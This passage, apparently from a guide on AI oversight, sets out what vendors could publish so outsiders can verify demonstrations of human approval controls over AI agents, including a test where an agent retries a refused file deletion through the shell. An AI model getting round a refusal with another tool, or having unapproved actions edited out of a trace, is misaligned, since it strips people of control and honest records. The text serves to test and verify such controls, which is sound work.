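A demonstration of oversight needs a similar record, with some additions:

| What to publish | What an outsider could then check |
|---|---|
| The version of the framework and model, with a hash of the program that ran | Whether the demonstration used the software that customers receive |
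| The full configuration, including approval rules, hooks, instruction files and saved permissions | Whether the control depends on settings that customers may not have |
| The full trace, with timestamps and the exact text of each prompt | Whether editing removed delays, errors or unapproved actions |
| The number of attempts, including failures, and how the vendor chose which to show | Whether the clean runs support a bound on the failure rate |
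| Every human intervention, including help before the run and between attempts | Whether the agent asked unaided, and who answered |
| At least one refused action | Whether the person's decision had any effect |

A full trace can contain passwords or private data, so the vendor should use invented files and accounts from the start. Removing sensitive parts afterward would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the trace is complete. For a hosted product, the vendor also has to identify the deployed version.

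The refused action should come from the same setup as the approved one. In the `customers.csv` example, the presenter would reject the deletion, let the run finish and show that the file is still there. A second request to delete the file, this time through the shell, would show whether the agent can bypass the refusal with another tool. If a scripted model makes the second request, the vendor should label that part of the demonstration as scripted.
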